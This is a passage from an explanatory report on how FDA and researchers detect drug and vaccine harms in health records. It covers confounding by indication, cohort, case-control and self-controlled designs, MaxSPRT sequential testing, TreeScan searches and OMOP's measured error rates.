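FDA plans to replace the distributed system. In November 2025 it told drug-company representatives that "Sentinel 3.0" would hold data on a central platform open to staff across the agency, according to the minutes in FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025). The next month FDA proposed funding 10 positions so that its own staff could run analyses instead of contractors. The website's *What's Happening with Sentinel* page still described the distributed approach in September 2026.

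FDA's *Sentinel 3.0_2026 Updated Market Research* (2026), a notice to potential contractors, divides the work into three contracts. A data broker would acquire health records, remove identifying details and license the data to FDA. A second contractor would operate a government-owned platform. A third would provide scientific support, including complex studies, so outside researchers would probably still do some of the analysis.

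With a central platform, FDA's analysts could follow up an odd result at once, without preparing another program for 13 partners. But it would not remove the largest delay in the pancreatitis study, the 90 to 120 days spent writing the protocol and getting it approved. The analysis and the report took about 30 days each. Privacy would depend more on how well the broker removed identifying details, since the records would no longer stay behind the partners' firewalls. FDA would also need to make sure the broker could still obtain medical charts and reach people who know each database's quirks, because its analysts would otherwise be less able to check what the codes represent.

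## How do analysts separate a drug's effect from the patient's illness?

Confounding in drug studies often arises because the illness that led a doctor to choose a drug also affects the chance of the outcome. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. A central platform would not remove confounding.

COX-2 painkillers such as celecoxib and rofecoxib are a useful example because randomised trials had already measured their effect on the stomach. People taking them had bleeding or ulcers about half as often as people taking older painkillers, according to the review *Nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), cyxlooxygenase-2 selective inhibitors (coxibs) and gastrointestinal harm* (2006). Doctors therefore tended to prescribe them to patients who were already likely to bleed. In Quebec, *Prescription channeling of COX-2 inhibitors and traditional nonselective nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory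 drugs* (Moride, Ducruet and colleagues, 2005) found that the odds of receiving a COX-2 drug instead of an older one were 4.2 times as high for people aged 75 or over as for adults under 55, and 57% higher for people who had previously been prescribed a stomach-protecting medicine.

COX-2 drugs had halved the risk of serious stomach complications in trials, but this benefit did not appear in claims data. In *High-dimensional propensity score adjustment in studies of treatment effects*, Schneeweiss, Rassen and colleagues (2009) followed older people in Pennsylvania for 180 days after their first prescription. Serious stomach complications occurred in 367 of 32,042 people who started a COX-2 drug and 185 of 17,611 who started an older painkiller, a relative risk of 1.09 (0.91 to 1.30).

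### Comparing people who start different drugs

A new-user cohort study imitates a randomised trial. The analyst finds people who start drug A or drug B after a washout, a period of perhaps 6 or 12 months in which they received neither. Follow-up begins with the first prescription, and the analyst counts outcomes in each group over a set time at risk. If an outcome takes months to develop, the analyst may ignore diagnoses in the first few months, since those illnesses probably began before treatment.

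Restricting a study to new users matters because people who have taken a drug for years are the ones who tolerated it. Those it harmed early may have stopped or died. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* (Her, Rouette and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of hormone replacement therapy. Several observational studies had suggested that it protected women's hearts, but a large placebo-controlled trial found more cardiovascular events among women who started it. One common explanation is that the earlier studies compared periods of use with periods of non-use instead of following women from their first dose.

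Drug B, the active comparator, treats the same complaint as drug A, so its users should resemble drug A's users more closely than people who take nothing do. The design assumes that, after adjustment for recorded differences, the choice between A and B is unrelated to the patient's risk of the outcome. This assumption failed for the COX-2 drugs because stomach risk was a reason to choose them. Some conditions have no suitable alternative drug, and restricting the study to new users of either drug makes it smaller. The comparison can also hide a harm. If both drugs double the risk of a heart attack, the relative risk between them is 1.

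Many studies do not use the full design. Of 89 studies examined in *New‐user and prevalent‐user designs and the definition of study time origin*, 40% reported restricting both groups to new users, and 52% had an active comparator.

### Propensity scores

Analysts often adjust a cohort study with a propensity score, the probability that a patient with a given recorded history would receive drug A instead of drug B. A statistical model estimates the score from age, past diagnoses, other medicines and similar information. A 78-year-old with a past ulcer might have a score of 0.9 for receiving a COX-2 drug instead of an older painkiller, and a healthy 50-year-old a score of 0.3. The analyst sorts patients into, say, ten groups by score, compares the two drugs within each group and combines the results. This compares the 78-year-old's outcome with those of the few similar patients who received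 the older painkiller.

Schneeweiss and colleagues automated the choice of which patient information to adjust for. Their program takes the 200 most common codes in each of eight kinds of data, such as hospital diagnoses or prescriptions. It turns each code into up to three yes-or-no variables: whether the code appears at all, whether its count reaches the median, and whether its count reaches the 75th percentile. The program ranks the resulting variables, up to 4,800 in total, by how much each could distort the comparison, given its links to the drug and the outcome, and keeps 500. Many have no obvious meaning for the study, but together they may stand in for things that bills omit, such as frailty.

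Adjusting for 15 variables chosen by the researchers lowered the relative risk of stomach complications from 1.09 to 0.94. Adding the 500 variables chosen by the program lowered it to 0.88 (0.73 to 1.06). Le, Poole and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of aggregation of drug and diagnostic codes*, applied the same method to younger people with arthritis. The adjustment lowered the relative risk in this group from 1.05 to 0.92 (0.62 to 1.37), still far from the 0.50 found in trials. On the logarithmic scale analysts use for ratios, it closed less than a fifth of the gap.

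Differences in dose, as well as unrecorded illness, may explain part of the remaining gap. Moride and colleagues found that 22% of prescriptions for older painkillers in Quebec were for low doses, compared with 3% for celecoxib, and that 31% of celecoxib prescriptions exceeded the standard dose. If American doctors prescribed in the same way, the older drugs would have appeared safer than they did in trials. *Channelling bias and the incidence of gastrointestinal haemorrhage* (MacDonald, Morant and colleagues, 2003) reports an adjusted relative risk of 0.36 in UK records, but its interval (0.14 to 0.97) is compatible with both the trials and the American results.

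A propensity score can balance only the patient characteristics that the records contain or closely reflect. *Application of a propensity score to adjust for channelling bias* (2004) compared propensity-score adjustment with ordinary regression on the individual risk factors for painkillers and stomach bleeding, and the two methods gave similar corrections.

### Working backwards from the outcome

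A case-control study starts with people who had the outcome and compares their drug use with that of matched controls, as Graham's team did with the Kaiser Permanente records. Bakhriansyah, Souverein and colleagues used this design to study Dutch painkiller users who were first admitted to hospital for a stomach perforation, ulcer or bleed between 1998 and 2012 (*Gastrointestinal toxicity among patients taking selective COX‐2 inhibitors or conventional NSAIDs*, 2017).

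Suppose 40 of 200 cases and 100 of 800 controls were taking the drug. The odds of use are 40 to 160 among cases and 100 to 700 among controls, so the odds ratio is 1.75. This is close to the relative risk if the controls use the drug about as often as the population the cases came from. If the controls rarely see a doctor, they will have fewer prescriptions of every kind, and even a harmless drug will seem to cause the outcome. Confounding by indication also remains unless the analyst matches or adjusts for it.

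The case-control design saves a lot of work when researchers have to interview people or read charts, because they need histories for only a sample of those without the outcome. This advantage doesn't apply to a claims database, which already contains everyone's history. In their systematic review, *Methods for drug safety signal detection*, Coste, Wong and colleagues (2022) list case-control analysis as the slowest method to run in OMOP's tests. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2019) urge researchers to abandon it for database studies in *A plea to stop using the case‐control design in retrospective database studies*.

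### Comparing patients with themselves

The self-controlled case series compares periods within the same person instead of comparing different people. It uses only patients who had the event, and tests whether those events happened during exposure to the drug more often than expected from the share of time patients were exposed. According to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, the statistician Farrington introduced the method in 1995, originally for vaccines.

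Suppose 100 patients had the event, and each has 360 days of records, including 60 days on the drug. Thirty events happened on drug days and 70 on other days. The rate ratio is (30/60) ÷ (70/300), or about 2.1. If the drug were harmless, we would expect about 17 of the 100 events on drug days, because those days make up a sixth of the total.

If a patient's ordinary daily risk is λ and the drug multiplies it by r, the expected number of events is 60λr in drug time and 300λ in the remaining time. The share in drug time is therefore 60r/(60r + 300), which doesn't depend on λ. Setting this share to 30% gives r = 2.1 again. Because λ cancels, so does the effect of smoking, family history and anything else that multiplies a patient's risk by a constant factor, even if nobody recorded it. Age changes over longer periods, so analysts usually divide the time into age bands. The method leaves out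 everyone who had no event, so it can't show how many extra events a drug causes per 1,000 users.

The method suits short or intermittent treatments and events with a sudden onset. *Self-controlled designs in pharmacoepidemiology involving electronic healthcare databases* treats these conditions as essential. The method also assumes that the event does not influence when people take the drug or how long they remain under observation.

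The first part of that assumption fails when patients start a drug because of early symptoms of the event. Suppose the drug in the example is harmless, but 16 of the 100 patients started it for pain that was the first sign of the event. All 16 of their events occur during time on the drug, and the other 84 are divided in proportion to time, with 14 on the drug and 70 off it. The totals are again 30 on the drug and 70 off it, so the rate ratio is still 2.1.

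An event that ends treatment also distorts the result. If the 30 patients who had the event on the drug stopped taking it halfway through, they would have 30 days of drug time each instead of 60. With the same 30 events in less drug time, the ratio would rise from 2.1 to about 2.6. An event that leads to treatment can make the drug look safer, because it falls just before drug time. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* gives the example of road accidents, after which people take painkillers.

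Sometimes analysts can see the problem in the data. In *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing*, hospital admissions dipped in the 28 days before vaccination, probably because ill people postponed their shots. Counting those days as ordinary time would have made the usual risk look too low and the vaccine look more dangerous than it was, so the researchers treated them as a separate period.

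Deaths also cause studies restricted to users of a drug to overstate its risk. Someone who dies of a heart attack in March never receives the drug they would have started in June, so the study omits that heart attack, which would have counted as an event outside drug time. If patients take only one course of the drug, starting observation at the first dose removes this problem.

The illness itself can also raise the risk of the suspected side effect for a few weeks, and comparing each patient's time on and off the drug doesn't remove that effect. Analysts can then run the same analysis on another drug for the same illness and divide one rate ratio by the other. *Overcoming time-varying confounding in self-controlled case series with active comparators* describes a study that linked proton pump inhibitors, a class of stomach-acid drugs, to heart attacks. The link disappeared when the researchers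 compared them with an older type of acid drug.

### Screening records for unusual patterns

Analysts can also run disproportionality analysis on health records, comparing the number of diagnoses that follow a prescription with the number expected from records for other drugs. The method is quick enough to repeat for thousands of drug-diagnosis pairs, but it assumes that users of the other drugs have a similar underlying risk. An arthritis drug will seem to cause heart attacks if most of the other records belong to younger people. The basic version also ignores how long each patient took the drug, although health records contain that information.

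Small counts also cause false alarms. If the analyst expected 0.1 events and one occurs, the ratio is 10. Many versions therefore pull ratios based on little data towards 1, for instance by adding 0.5 to both counts. This lowers the ratio to 1.5 ÷ 0.6, or 2.5, while the ratio for 100 events against an expected 10 falls only from 10 to 9.6.

Temporal pattern discovery adds a comparison with the period before treatment. Suppose 40 new users of a drug have the event in the month after their first prescription, and 20 would be expected based on people starting other drugs, a ratio of 2. If the same people had 30 events in an earlier control period when 20 were expected, their ratio was already 1.5 before they took the drug. Dividing 2 by 1.5 gives an adjusted ratio of 1.33. This adjustment works if the patients' extra risk is the same in both periods, but not if their illness worsened shortly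 before the prescription, which may be why the doctor wrote it.

### How one question produces many answers

After choosing a design, an analyst still has to set its details. Schneeweiss et al. and Le et al. both used new-user cohorts to compare COX-2 drugs with older painkillers, but they set the details differently.

| Choice | Schneeweiss and colleagues | Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Washout | 18 months | 6 months |
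| Time at risk | 180 days | 60 days |
| Outcome | Hospital diagnosis, or a doctor's bill for treating bleeding | The same, plus outpatient diagnoses |
| Covariates | Demographic details, 15 chosen by researchers and 500 by program | Age, sex, year and up to 500 chosen by program |

All of these choices are defensible. A longer washout makes it more certain that patients are new users but excludes people who changed insurer recently. A longer time at risk catches slower harms but makes sudden ones harder to detect. Counting outpatient diagnoses adds cases, but some of them are doubtful. Adjusting for more covariates can remove more confounding, but a variable that predicts only the choice of drug can make the estimate less precise and can even increase its bias.

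Two options for each of the four choices give 16 possible analyses, and three options give 81. Some of the studies that Coste and colleagues reviewed tested up to 126 combinations of settings. The way a program groups codes also affects the estimates. Le and colleagues tried 16 groupings, and the best combination brought their estimates up to 19% closer to the trial result.

The number of days that analysts count as at risk after each prescription can decide whether a drug is flagged. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* examines the antibiotic moxifloxacin and cellulitis, a skin infection that the drug is not believed to cause. With 30 days at risk, the rate ratio was 1.07 (0.78 to 1.46). With 15 days, it was 1.46 (1.02 to 2.08), a false alarm. One plausible reason is that doctors prescribed the antibiotic for infections they recorded as cellulitis only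 a few days later.

An analyst who ran 16 independent analyses of a harmless drug and reported the most alarming one would have a statistically significant false alarm 56% of the time. In practice, the analyses share the same patients, so the figure is lower, but it is still above the 5% expected from a single analysis. Fixing the protocol in advance prevents this kind of selection, but it doesn't show that the chosen analysis is a good one. That requires testing it on drugs whose effects are already known.

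### Which designs researchers have used for which task

Coste and colleagues found 101 studies of signal detection in health records. They counted 52 uses of disproportionality methods, compared with 15 of the self-controlled case series, 13 of case-control studies, 10 of temporal pattern discovery and 5 of new-user cohorts. One study could contribute several uses. Disproportionality is probably popular more because it is simple and was already used with spontaneous reports than because it is accurate, since in some tests it did little better than guessing.

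For the widest searches, researchers have mostly used sequence symmetry analysis. It compares how many patients had the outcome after starting a drug with how many had it before. The two numbers should be about equal if the drug has no effect. To search for any harm from one drug, researchers have used the tree-based scan statistic. It arranges diagnoses in a hierarchy, so that small excesses in several related heart conditions can show up as one larger excess in heart disease, and it corrects for the number of diagnoses tested. Researchers have combined it with both new-user cohorts and self-controlled designs.

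The new-user cohort is better suited to testing a specific suspicion and estimating the size of the harm, because it can give the number of extra cases per 1,000 users. Self-controlled designs are strongest for sudden events. One study using the self-controlled case series flagged lymphoma, a slow-developing cancer, in users of the arthritis drug adalimumab, but it included no negative controls, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. Several teams have used case-control studies to search for drugs that cause cancer, but none measured how often the method was right. Only 10 of the 101 studies reported performance separately by type of drug or outcome, so an analyst who suspects a slow-developing harm has little evidence for choosing one design over another.

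## How are false alarms limited when data are checked again and again?

An analyst who tests a harmless drug against the same outcome every week may eventually see an apparent excess of cases by chance. Testing that drug once against 1,000 diagnoses, at the usual 5% level, should also produce about 50 false alarms. Statisticians have developed adjustments for both repeated testing and wide searches, which control chance errors but do not remove confounding or correct faulty data.

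### Why repeated looks need a stricter threshold

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. That 5% applies to a single test, and Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, showed how the risk of a false alarm grows when researchers repeat the test as a trial's data accumulate. If two treatments are equally good, two looks at the data give an 8% chance of at least one significant difference, five looks give 14%, ten give 19% and 100 give 37%. The chance approaches 100% as the number of looks grows. Ten independent tests would give 40%, and the figure for ten looks is lower because successive looks share patients.

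Researchers can bring the overall false-alarm rate back to 5% by making each test stricter. The significance threshold for each test drops to 1.58% with five looks at the data and 1.06% with ten. Pocock illustrated this with a lymphoma trial, which he treated as having five planned analyses. At the last one, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one drug combination and 31 of 59 on the other. Chance would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time, which could count as significant in a trial analysed only once but does not meet the 1.58% threshold.

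Klim McPherson had published almost the same threshold for ten looks in 1974. He also stressed that researchers should fix the number and timing of looks in advance, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. A fixed schedule suits a trial whose organisers meet twice a year better than it suits vaccine surveillance, where new data may arrive every week and a delay could expose many more people to a harm.

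### A test for data that arrive every week

The Vaccine Safety Datalink is a network of US health plans sponsored by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events* (Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2007) described how the network began weekly testing with a new meningococcal vaccine for adolescents. It used the maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which Kulldorff and colleagues set out in full in 2011. Brown's team used the same test in its replay of old insurance claims for rofecoxib and other drugs.

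The test compares the number of events after vaccination, c, with the number expected without vaccination, m. Analysts estimate m from the usual rate of the outcome in people of the same age and sex. If the vaccine is harmless and the events are independent, c follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly c events is e⁻ᵐmᶜ/c!. If the vaccine multiplies the risk by r, the expected number becomes rm, and the probability is e⁻ʳᵐ(rm)ᶜ/c!.

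Dividing the second probability by the first gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a harmful vaccine explains the count than a harmless one. The factorials cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is

c ln r − (r − 1)m.

Nobody knows r in advance, so the test uses the value that makes this expression largest. Its slope with respect to r is c/r − m, which equals zero when r = c/m. Substituting that value gives the test statistic:

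c ln(c/m) − (c − m).

The formula applies when c is greater than m. Otherwise the statistic is zero, because the test looks only for an increase in risk.

If analysts expected 5 seizures by a certain week and 12 occurred, the statistic would be 12 ln(2.4) − 7, or about 3.51. This means that a vaccine that multiplied the risk by 2.4 would be about 33 times as likely as a harmless one to produce exactly 12 seizures.

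Whether 3.51 counts as a signal depends on how long the analysts plan to keep testing. They set the maximum length in advance, measured in expected events instead of months because nobody knows how quickly people will take up the vaccine. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives the critical value for each length, which a harmless vaccine has a 5% chance of reaching at some point before surveillance ends. For a maximum of 10 expected events, the critical value is 3.468, so 12 seizures would produce a signal. For a maximum of 12, it is 3.512, and the same data would fall just short.

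For a maximum of 20 expected seizures, the critical value is 3.628, and a signal would require 13 seizures when 5 were expected. An analyst who planned a single test at that point would need only 10, so being able to stop at any time requires three more.

### Early detection and statistical power

A longer surveillance period increases the test's power, which is its probability of detecting a real harm. But it also requires a higher critical value, which can delay a signal. The following figures from Kulldorff and Silva show this trade-off.

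| Maximum length (expected events) | Critical value | Power if risk rises by 50% | Power if risk doubles | Average expected events before a doubling produces a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.297 | 19% | 45% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 3.468 | 28% | 69% | 4.1 |
| 20 | 3.628 | 45% | 92% | 7.0 |
| 50 | 3.820 | 80% | Over 99.9% | 8.9 |

For an outcome with 10 expected events a year among vaccinated people, a maximum of 20 expected events allows up to two years of surveillance. The test would detect a doubled risk 92% of the time, after an average of about eight months. Extending surveillance to five years would make detection almost certain, but the average time to a signal would rise to nearly 11 months, partly because the average would then include harms that the shorter programme would have missed.

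Kulldorff and Silva argue that the priorities in surveillance differ from those in a clinical trial. Running an existing surveillance system for another year costs little, unlike recruiting more patients for a trial. A few weeks' delay matters more in surveillance, because most people who receive the product are outside the database and continue to receive it until someone warns of the risk.

Very early signals can rest on too little evidence. If surveillance runs to a maximum of 20 expected events, a single case triggers a signal if it occurs when fewer than 0.01 cases were expected. Requiring at least six cases removes such signals and lowers the critical value to 2.998. For a doubled risk, power rises to 95% and the average signal comes slightly sooner, after 6.6 expected events instead of 7.0. But very dangerous products are detected later. If the vaccine multiplied the risk by ten, the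 signal would come after 0.60 expected events instead of 0.28. Kulldorff and Silva consider a minimum of three to six cases reasonable.

### Why nine of the Datalink's first ten signals were false

*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reviewed three years of this testing among 9.2 million people a year. The Datalink monitored five vaccines, each for five to seven outcomes chosen in advance. Of the ten signals that appeared, one led to a change in national vaccination policy, and the other nine proved spurious when investigated.

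The confirmed signal appears to be febrile seizures (fits brought on by fever) after a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (MMRV). HCSRN's *Vaccine Safety Datalink* lists a comparison of this vaccine with separate measles-mumps-rubella and varicella vaccines among the project's accomplishments. CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)* lists the resulting paper, published by Klein and colleagues in 2010. The comparison mattered because young children have febrile seizures for many reasons, and the separate vaccines offered protection against the same diseases.

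Chance is unlikely to explain most of the nine false signals. Checking five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each makes 25 to 35 comparisons. With a 5% false-alarm rate for each comparison, chance would produce one or two false signals on average. Yih and colleagues attributed some of the signals to chance, but they also found imprecise background rates, changes in how doctors coded diagnoses, unsuitable comparison groups and other confounding.

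MaxSPRT treats the expected number of events as known, so an underestimate can create a false signal. In the seizure example, if the correct expected number were 7.5 instead of 5, the statistic for 12 cases would fall from 3.51 to 1.14. Continued testing makes this problem worse. If the true background rate is 1.5 times the analysts' estimate, a harmless vaccine produces the same data as a vaccine that raises a correctly estimated rate by 50%. The power figures for a 50% increase are therefore also the false-alarm rates for this mistake: 45% with a maximum of 20 expected events, 80% with a maximum of 50, and 98% with a maximum of 100, although the nominal rate is 5% in each case.

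Analysts can avoid historical rates by comparing vaccinated people with a group observed at the same time, or with themselves at another time. A binomial version of MaxSPRT tests whether too many of the events fall in the vaccinated group or period. In a doctoral thesis, Leite (2018) identified 31 near real-time vaccine surveillance systems and found that the Poisson version was used more often than the binomial one (44% compared with 24%). Only 75% of the studies addressed confounding, mostly by adjusting the expected rate.

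Yih and colleagues consider it indispensable to follow up a signal with chart review, checks for clusters of cases in time and further adjustment for confounding. They corrected some causes of false signals in the Datalink but expect others to arise in any active surveillance system.

### FDA's 2021 signals after a COVID-19 vaccine

FDA used the Poisson version of MaxSPRT to monitor COVID-19 vaccines in Medicare patients aged 65 or over. Every week, its analysts compared the number of cases of each of 14 outcomes after vaccination with the number they expected from earlier rates, adjusted for age, sex, race and nursing-home residence. They set the false-alarm rate at 1% instead of 5% because they were running so many tests. They also waited for at least three cases before testing an outcome.

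In July 2021 the agency announced four signals for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in *Initial Results of Near Real-Time Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021). *Surveillance of COVID-19 vaccine safety among elderly persons* gives the rate ratios in data up to January 2022, when the study included 17.4 million vaccinated people. The ratio was 1.54 for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), 1.42 for heart attack, 1.44 for immune thrombocytopenia (a loss of platelets caused by the immune system) and 1.91 for disseminated intravascular coagulation (widespread abnormal clotting).

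With 14 outcomes and three vaccines, a 1% false-alarm rate per test would produce fewer than one false signal on average. Four signals for the same vaccine therefore suggested either a real effect or a shared bias. FDA noted that many high-risk people with other serious illnesses had received the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. The expected rates accounted for nursing-home residence but not these illnesses. Monitoring in the Datalink and in Veterans Administration health records had not flagged any of the four outcomes.

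When the analysts then switched to background rates from the same calendar months in earlier years, only the signal for pulmonary embolism remained. It disappeared when they used rates from 2020, after the pandemic had begun. They also found changes in coding. For example, 46% of the heart attacks in the study period were coded as caused by a shortage of oxygen to the heart without a new clot in its arteries, compared with 28% in the historical data.

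A self-controlled study later compared the first weeks after vaccination with a later period in the same people. The rate ratio for heart attack after the first two Pfizer-BioNTech doses was 1.17 (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.28). The ratio fell to 1.04 (0.91 to 1.18) after the researchers adjusted for season and misdiagnosed cases and excluded people who had already had COVID-19.

The results for pulmonary embolism were harder to interpret. The adjusted ratio for cases treated in hospital was 1.19 (1.03 to 1.38) after the first two doses but 0.86 (0.78 to 0.95) after a booster. The same vaccine is unlikely to cause clots after the first two doses and prevent them after a booster, so at least one result probably reflects remaining bias.

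For immune thrombocytopenia, doctors reviewed a sample of medical records and confirmed only 4% of the cases identified by the original billing codes. The adjusted ratio was 2.15, with an interval from 0.42 to 10.95, which was too wide to confirm a harm or rule out a large one. In December 2022, 17 months after announcing the signals, FDA said it had found no new causal relationship between the vaccine and the four outcomes.

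In three other databases, FDA's weekly tests also detected an accepted harm, the severe allergic reaction anaphylaxis. The tests flagged it after both the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines, at about 4 to 12 times the expected rate. An excess that large is much harder to explain by small differences between patients or an imprecise background rate.

### Searching thousands of outcomes at once

MaxSPRT requires analysts to choose the outcomes in advance. To search for an unexpected harm, they could test every diagnosis and divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 diagnoses, the threshold for each would be 0.005%. But this correction could miss a harm that doctors record under several related codes, because each code might contain only a few extra cases.

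TreeScan is the software for the tree-based scan statistic, which searches the hierarchy of diagnoses described earlier. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* gives the example of paralytic ileus, in which the bowel stops moving. This diagnosis is a leaf on the large branch for diseases of the digestive system. TreeScan tests the leaf, the branch and the groups between them for an excess of cases.

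One version scores each group with the MaxSPRT formula. Suppose three related diagnoses each have 8 cases when 4 were expected. Each diagnosis alone scores 1.5, but the branch containing all three has 24 cases when 12 were expected and scores 4.6.

To judge whether 4.6 is unusual, the software simulates many data sets in which the drug has no effect. In each one, it scans the whole tree and records the highest score. If 29 of 999 simulated trees contain a score of at least 4.6, the p-value is (29 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.03. This p-value accounts for the testing of every leaf and branch because 4.6 is compared with the highest score anywhere in each simulated tree. With a 5% threshold, a harmless drug has about a 5% chance of producing any alert if the comparison is unbiased.

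Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 44 studies of the TreeScan method in *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*. All ten studies of drug side effects compared the drug with other drugs. Most used a model that tests whether the drug's users had more cases of a diagnosis than expected. If the drug's users and the comparison group are equal in number and the drugs have the same effect, each case is equally likely to come from either group. Of the 16 vaccine studies, 11 also looked for clusters of cases in time after vaccination by comparing different periods in the same people.

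Li and colleagues caution that confounding can still bias TreeScan's results. Analysts can reduce it by first matching new users of two drugs on their propensity scores, which worked well in simulations. But the matching has to control confounding adequately for every diagnosis in the tree. An analyst studying only heart attacks can choose a comparison drug with heart risk in mind, but no single comparison drug will suit thousands of outcomes.

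*A novel data mining application to detect safety signals* reports that TreeScan found only adverse events already associated with the diabetes drug canagliflozin.

### What Sentinel's searches have found

FDA ran three TreeScan pilots in Sentinel in 2022, covering all outcomes except cancer and pregnancy-related ones. According to the Sentinel Operations Center, the agency chose products with at least 25,000 new users. The three products were semaglutide for diabetes, erenumab for preventing migraine and filgrastim-sndz, which raises white blood cell counts.

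The semaglutide search produced alerts for nausea and vomiting, diarrhoea and constipation, all known side effects. It also produced alerts for obesity and sleep apnoea. Doctors often prescribe semaglutide to patients with these conditions, so the alerts probably reflect who received the drug. A correction for testing thousands of outcomes cannot remove such alerts, because they come from real differences between the groups rather than chance.

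Erenumab produced alerts for constipation, headache, abnormal brain scans, sepsis, pneumonia, cough, COVID-19 and a group of disorders of the brain's blood vessels. The drug treats headache, and patients with severe headaches are more likely to have a brain scan. FDA reviewers examined the histories of individual patients with the blood-vessel disorders and thought erenumab was unlikely to have caused them. The filgrastim-sndz alerts were mainly for muscle and bone symptoms, which are common with this kind of drug. FDA took no further action on any of the pilot alerts.

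The agency then made these searches part of its routine work and analysed five more products. Dupilumab treats eczema and asthma, risankizumab and guselkumab treat psoriasis, baloxavir treats influenza, and a combination pill containing bictegravir treats HIV. The results generally matched what trials had already shown. FDA reported the same total, eight products, to drug companies in December 2025.

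Two of Sentinel's analyses produced alerts that FDA entered into its formal process for newly identified safety signals. FDA closed both at the preliminary stage because it concluded that the available information did not justify a full evaluation, and it continued routine monitoring. As of the Operations Center's September 2025 assessment, FDA had not reported a new harm confirmed through these searches. TreeScan can detect some real effects, as it did with the known side effects nausea and constipation. But these are common and start soon after treatment, so detecting them is little evidence of how often the method would miss a rare or delayed harm.

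## How often were the methods wrong when OMOP tested them?

The 2007 Act gave FDA two years to develop "validated methods" for finding drug risks in linked health records. There was little evidence at the time of how often the existing methods gave the right answer, so FDA and the drug industry set up OMOP to produce it. Racoosin (2025), in *Accumulated wisdom from 3 decades of pre- and postmarket safety review*, describes OMOP as a public-private partnership to develop data infrastructure and methods for safety surveillance. She was the scientific lead of FDA's Sentinel Initiative from 2009 to 2011.

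The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a charity that supports the US government's medical research agency, funded OMOP with contributions from 17 drug companies (including Merck, the maker of rofecoxib) and their US trade association. The companies had a stake in the results because a method prone to false alarms could hurt sales of a safe drug. Several of OMOP's investigators also worked for Johnson & Johnson. One of them, Berlin, stressed in 2013 that OMOP released its code and documentation, which allowed outsiders to rerun the tests. But Coste and colleagues found in 2022 that OMOP's early reports were no longer on its successor's website, so some of the first results are now hard to check.

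OMOP's researchers ran many methods on the same reference set and counted the errors. In an ordinary safety study, researchers apply one method to one drug in one database, and nobody can tell from the result how wrong it is.

### The first test: 53 pairs in ten databases

The first experiment paired ten drugs or drug classes with ten outcomes. Of the 100 pairs, the researchers scored the methods on nine they accepted as real harms and 44 they considered harmless. The data came from six claims databases and four sets of electronic health records, covering about 130 million people. Ryan (2011), in *Establishing Operating Characteristics of Active Surveillance Approaches*, lists 13 methods, which analysts could set up in 1,172 different ways. The main comparison, published in 2012, covered eight of the methods.

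Some pairs were easy to get right, but most were harder. ACE inhibitors (a class of blood-pressure drugs) can cause angioedema (a sudden swelling under the skin), and nearly every method found this link in nearly every database. Ryan gives a full count of errors for the high-dimensional propensity score, a program that picks hundreds of variables to adjust for. The researchers ran it in each database and pooled the results with a random-effects meta-analysis, which allows the drug's effect to differ between databases. They flagged a pair if the whole 95% confidence interval was above 1.

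| | Real harm | Harmless pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 9 | 44 | 53 |

The method's sensitivity was 56% (5 of 9), its specificity was 82% (36 of 44) and its positive predictive value was 38% (5 of 13). It classified 77% of the pairs correctly (41 of 53). A method that never flagged anything would have classified 83% correctly, because 44 of the 53 pairs were harmless.

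Chance explains few of the false alarms. If the estimates were unbiased, each harmless pair would have a 2.5% chance of an interval entirely above 1, so we would expect about one false alarm among the 44 pairs, but there were eight. Two of the eight involved amphotericin B, which the method linked to liver failure and to aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow. Doctors give this drug for life-threatening fungal infections, often to people whose bone marrow or other organs are already failing, so confounding by indication is a likely cause. Other false alarms linked beta blockers to hip fractures and older antipsychotics to kidney failure.

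One of the four harms the method missed was bleeding, the best-known side effect of warfarin, which prevents blood clots. The other three were heart attacks with tricyclic antidepressants, liver injury with certain antibiotics, and hospital stays for stomach ulcers with bisphosphonates, which treat weak bones.

Nine real harms are too few to measure sensitivity well. The 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 9 runs from about 21% to 86%. The interval for specificity is narrower, about 67% to 92%, and excludes the 97.5% that an unbiased method should achieve.

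The other methods in Ryan's comparison had similar problems, and all of them flagged more than 15% of the harmless pairs at the usual level of statistical significance. AUCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.77 and were highest for the high-dimensional propensity score. But an AUC based on nine positive controls is uncertain by roughly plus or minus 0.2, so this ranking is weak evidence of which method is best. Ryan also used the settings for each method that performed best on these same pairs, which probably made all of the scores somewhat too high.

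Sequential methods did much worse. Coste and colleagues report AUCs of 0.23 to 0.38 for MaxSPRT and a related test in OMOP's 2011 results, apparently from a single health system's records. An AUC below 0.5 means the tests usually scored harmless drug-outcome pairs above real harms.

### What these error rates mean for a wide search

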